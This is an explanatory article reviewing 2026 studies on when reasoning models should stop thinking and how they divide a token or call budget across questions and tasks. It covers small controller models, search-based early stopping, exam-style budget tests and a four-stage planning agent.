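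A language model's reasoning can end in several ways. A user or developer can set a limit in advance, such as 4,000 tokens. If the model doesn't reach the limit, it stops when it writes a special marker that ends its reasoning. Training shapes how readily it writes that marker. An engineer can also add a separate controller that reads the reasoning as it grows and intervenes.

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on reasoning is hard to set beforehand, because it is hard to predict from the question alone how much a particular model will need. One small model in the paper's comparison averaged 2,857 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 10,570 on the harder AIME 2024. A limit of 4,000 tokens would be more than enough for many MATH-500 problems but would cut the model off on many AIME problems.

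Ideally, a model would stop reasoning when more tokens would no longer improve its answer enough to justify the extra computation. In 2024, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt to apply this idea, the value of computation, to language models.

### Stopping on a single question

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have found the answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, divided three models' solutions to MATH-500 problems into steps and looked for the first step that contained the correct answer. Each model continued past that step in more than half of cases. In one example, a model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

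Some of those extra tokens may have been sensible checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 problems out of 100, and checking corrects 10 of the other 20. The check is useful because it raises the score from 80 to 90. But 80 of the 90 correct solutions already had the right answer before the check, so in those 80 the check would count as redundant by this measure.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence from a search that develops several chains of reasoning at once. At each step, the search extends every chain and keeps those with the highest average token probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per response. When the search kept four chains, the model got 92% right and its responses averaged 2,609 tokens. In wide searches, the marker that ends the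 reasoning was consistently the model's top choice as soon as it appeared among the likely next tokens.

The result depended on ranking each chain as a whole. When the search ranked chains only by the probability of their latest token, responses became even shorter, but accuracy fell to 79%. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time, and that ordinary sampling hides it.

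Saying that the model "knows" when to stop is a strong claim. Its probabilities contain useful information about when to stop, but a model writing a single chain has no other chains to compare it with. The search also uses many more tokens than its average of 2,609, which covers only the response it returns. Writing all four chains would take roughly 9,000 tokens, more than twice as many as ordinary sampling.

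A model can learn from the search during training and then work without it. Huang and colleagues used the search for two of the eight solutions that a model wrote to each practice problem, and rewarded correct answers as usual. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 without the search was 93.0%, up from 91.6%, and its average solution length was 2,141 tokens, down from 3,871. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, also improved slightly on MATH-500, but on two harder sets it lost about a percentage point of accuracy while using almost half as many tokens.

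### A small model that steers a larger one

Wen and colleagues leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a controller with 4 billion parameters, which steers the model but never helps to solve the problem. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, the controller picks one of four actions: let the model continue, ask it to be more concise, ask it to skip to the shortest remaining derivation, or tell it to conclude. Each action except the first adds one sentence to the model's text.

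The controller steers eight attempts at each practice problem and learns from their scores. A wrong attempt scores −1 regardless of length. A correct one scores 1, plus up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other correct attempts. If three attempts are correct and take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the four mathematics and science tests in their main comparison, it raised that model's average accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0% and shortened its output by 47.3%. Without further training, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut its output by 53.7%. It shortened the output of a 32-billion-parameter model by a similar proportion, but accuracy stayed about the same.

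The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. Wen and colleagues also took most of the figures for other methods from earlier papers, whose settings they matched, instead of rerunning the methods.

Skill at solving problems did not make a model a good controller. When Wen and colleagues put the much larger GPT-5.6-Luna in charge of the same 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 30.0%, well below the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with no controller. The larger models tended to push the reasoner to finish quickly on difficult problems. Before training, the small controller did this too, instructing the reasoner to be concise in 86.9% of its decisions on the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it let the reasoner continue in 77.2% of its decisions on these problems.

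The controller must give its decision in one line with no explanation, so it does not deliberate about that decision. A person also had to choose the size of the bonus for short answers. When Wen and colleagues doubled it, the controller saved more tokens, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 82.0%, below the 85.2% the model scored by itself.

### One budget for many questions

A model that stops reasoning at a good point on one question may still divide its effort poorly among several. Fan, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. At the start, the model saw all the questions, their point values and a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them later.

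Suppose an exam has three questions and a budget of 10,000 tokens:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6,000 | 2 |

A model that answers the questions in order uses 8,000 tokens on the first, cannot finish either of the others and scores 2 points. If it skips the first question, it can solve the other two with 9,000 tokens and score 22.

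Fan and colleagues made 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven models: five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. To estimate a model's effort on each question, they found the question labels (Q1, Q2 and so on) in its reasoning and attributed the text after each label to that question. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two orderings are unrelated.

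The models tended to work through the questions in the order they appeared on the page, with an average correlation of 0.68. Their effort hardly followed the point values, with correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions. Harder questions got more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in the shortest exams to 0.11 in the longest. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reacted to difficulty once they had started a question, rather than planning for it.

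The share of questions on which the five open models did substantial work fell from 80% in the shortest exams to 40% in the longest. The smaller DeepSeek model worked on fewer than 5 out of 20 questions.

Answering questions in order was reasonable in the exams where Fan and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.68. Every question was worth 10 points, so the questions differed only in difficulty, which the model had to guess. Ignoring the point values when they varied is harder to defend, since reading them takes almost no effort.

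Fan and colleagues tested whether the models chose worthwhile questions by treating each exam as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to earn the most points within the token budget. They calculated each question's value by letting the model attempt it separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then dividing the question's points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong had a value of zero. In 10-question exams with random point values, the questions a model worked on had an average overlap of 0.59 with the same number of highest-value questions, exactly what chance would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions was 0.76. The models also spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed in the separate attempts, where they had far more tokens available.

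A single separate attempt gives only a rough measure of how much of the budget a question needs, and no model could have known these figures before it started. The comparison therefore does not show how many points a realistic planner would have gained. Fan and colleagues ran another test that gives some idea, in which they divided the budget equally among the questions and asked each one separately. In the 20-question exams, all seven models did better this way, by 5 percentage points on average, although part of the gain may come from not seeing the other questions. In the 5-question exams, scores were 2.6 points lower with the equal division.

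When told to plan the budget wisely, the open models worked on 54% of the questions in the 20-question exams, up from 40%. But they still mostly followed the order on the page, and the correlation between their effort and the point values fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Telling them they could skip questions helped less, and suggesting that they recheck their answers did not help at all.

The disadvantage of following the page order was clearest when the easy questions were worth the most. If those questions came first, working in order was close to the best plan. When Fan and colleagues put the hard, low-value questions first instead, the two DeepSeek models lost 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

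The open models mostly did not lose points from this change, and Qwen3-32B tended to work on the later questions first. So at least one model could depart from the page order when the later questions were both easier and worth more. The models also worked in order on exams about short pieces of code, where the budget covered only about three questions, but Fan and colleagues did not rearrange those exams by difficulty. Five of the seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

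### Whether these findings conflict

Models can tell when to stop reasoning but cannot ration it, and these findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. On a single question, a model has to recognise that its answer is ready, while in an exam it also has to judge whether the next thousand tokens would be more useful on another question. If it is stuck on a question it will never solve, it never gets the signal that an answer is ready, however reliable that signal is.

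The two abilities still affect each other, because a model that overthinks early questions has less of its budget left for later ones. An experimenter could measure this effect by giving the exams to a model before and after it learns to stop sooner. If its choice of questions stayed just as poor but its score rose, overthinking would explain part of the loss.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found another way in which a model can have useful information without acting on it. In the paper's task, a model sees a series of yes-or-no labels for 16 positions. A simple predictor assumes the answer is yes from some position upwards. If the labels at the top keep being no, the true pattern may be an interval, which the simple predictor cannot represent. The model can accept a penalty to switch to a predictor that allows for both patterns.

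Switching is worthwhile when the gain per round multiplied by the number of rounds left exceeds the one-time loss from switching. This ignores other options, such as recording a single exception. A gain of 0.3 per round adds up to 6 over 20 rounds, which is enough to make up for a loss of 4 but not a loss of 8. Over 10 rounds it adds up to only 3, which is too little in both cases.

Li and colleagues tested 13 language model versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the points where switching was best, the models' predictions had shifted towards the interval pattern between 53% and 65% of the time. Yet ten of the 13 never switched at those points, and the other three switched in a way that did not depend on their predictions. When told the gain per round, eleven responded to it but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason before answering weighed all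 of these in nearly the right proportions. But when they had to work out the gain from the labels, only one finished its reasoning, and its decisions still did not reflect what switching would achieve.

These models could therefore compare a gain with a price if they were given the gain and could reason first. Estimating the gain was harder. The exams require a similar estimate, because a model has to guess how many tokens a question will take and how likely it is to succeed. That might explain why it does not use the points, which are only part of the calculation. Another possible explanation is that the label task explicitly requires a decision, whereas a model taking an exam can keep writing without stopping to choose.

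### A controller for long tasks

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent that has to choose its next piece of work explicitly. Language models called workers attempt the task, check earlier attempts or repair them. A controller, which uses the same underlying model, decides what the workers should do. Each of its cycles has four stages:

1. *Assess.* The controller updates a short summary of what the work has established so far.
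2. *Propose.* It lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. *Evaluate.* It compares the likely benefit of each step with its cost, now taking the remaining budget into account.
4. *Dispatch.* It gives the chosen work to the workers, along with the earlier results they need, or submits an answer.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a direct-control agent with the same workers and the same allowance of calls (requests to a language model). The controller's own calls count towards the allowance. The agent chooses each action in a single call, after reading the whole history of the run.

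One test was ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. With an allowance of 1,200 calls and GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the four-stage agent passed 71.5% of the hidden checks and direct control passed 63.7%. The other tests covered mathematical proofs, visual puzzles and problems with many dependent steps, with an allowance of 100 calls. The table gives the scores for direct control, then for the four-stage agent:

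| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Many-step problems | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four-stage agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which is encouraging, but many of the differences are small. The proof test has only 30 problems, and the 2.5-point difference on the visual puzzles is three puzzles out of 120. Dahal and colleagues do not claim that every difference is statistically significant.

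The four-stage agent also differs from direct control in having separate stages, a short summary in place of the full history, and its own way of looking up earlier results. The comparison cannot show which of these helped. The agents did different amounts of work, too. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the four-stage agent used nearly all of its allowance with every model. Part of the four-stage agent's advantage may come from working longer. But more work was not enough by itself. When direct control with Opus 4.8 was allowed more calls, it roughly doubled the number it used, from 376 to 768, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

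The controller sometimes judged the work much more accurately than the workers did. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' own confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. On chess problems, however, the four-stage agent did worse than direct control. From a preliminary look at some of these runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that the agent kept reconsidering answers that were already right.

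Control can also take more calls than it saves. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, the four-stage agent with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. Each cycle takes at least four calls before any worker starts. On the other three tests, where a worker takes one call, an agent with 25 calls and two workers per cycle could complete four cycles, using 16 calls for control and only 8 for the problem.

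### Who controls the controller

The designers, Dahal and colleagues, fixed the four stages and wrote the instructions for when to stop. On the proofs, puzzles and many-step problems, the controller should continue if there is any doubt about its best answer. On ProgramBench, it should continue if the answer to "would one more worker dispatch add more than nothing?" is yes.

That rule suits a test that gives no credit for unused calls. If each call cost money, the rule would keep the controller working too long. The controller has no instruction to question the rule or to skip a stage when the next step is obvious.

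Other researchers have added a level above this one. Dahal and colleagues mention Meta-Harness and similar systems, which improve the software that coordinates an agent's model calls, some by learning from the agent's failures. They say researchers are still investigating whether this works better than simpler ways of using more computation.

A second level might need very little reasoning to choose between the two agents. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, direct control was 6.1 points better with an allowance of 400 calls, and the four-stage agent was 1.9 points better with 1,200. A designer could have the software check the allowance once and use direct control whenever it is small. The designer would have to test allowances between these two to set the switching point, which might differ for another model or kind of task.
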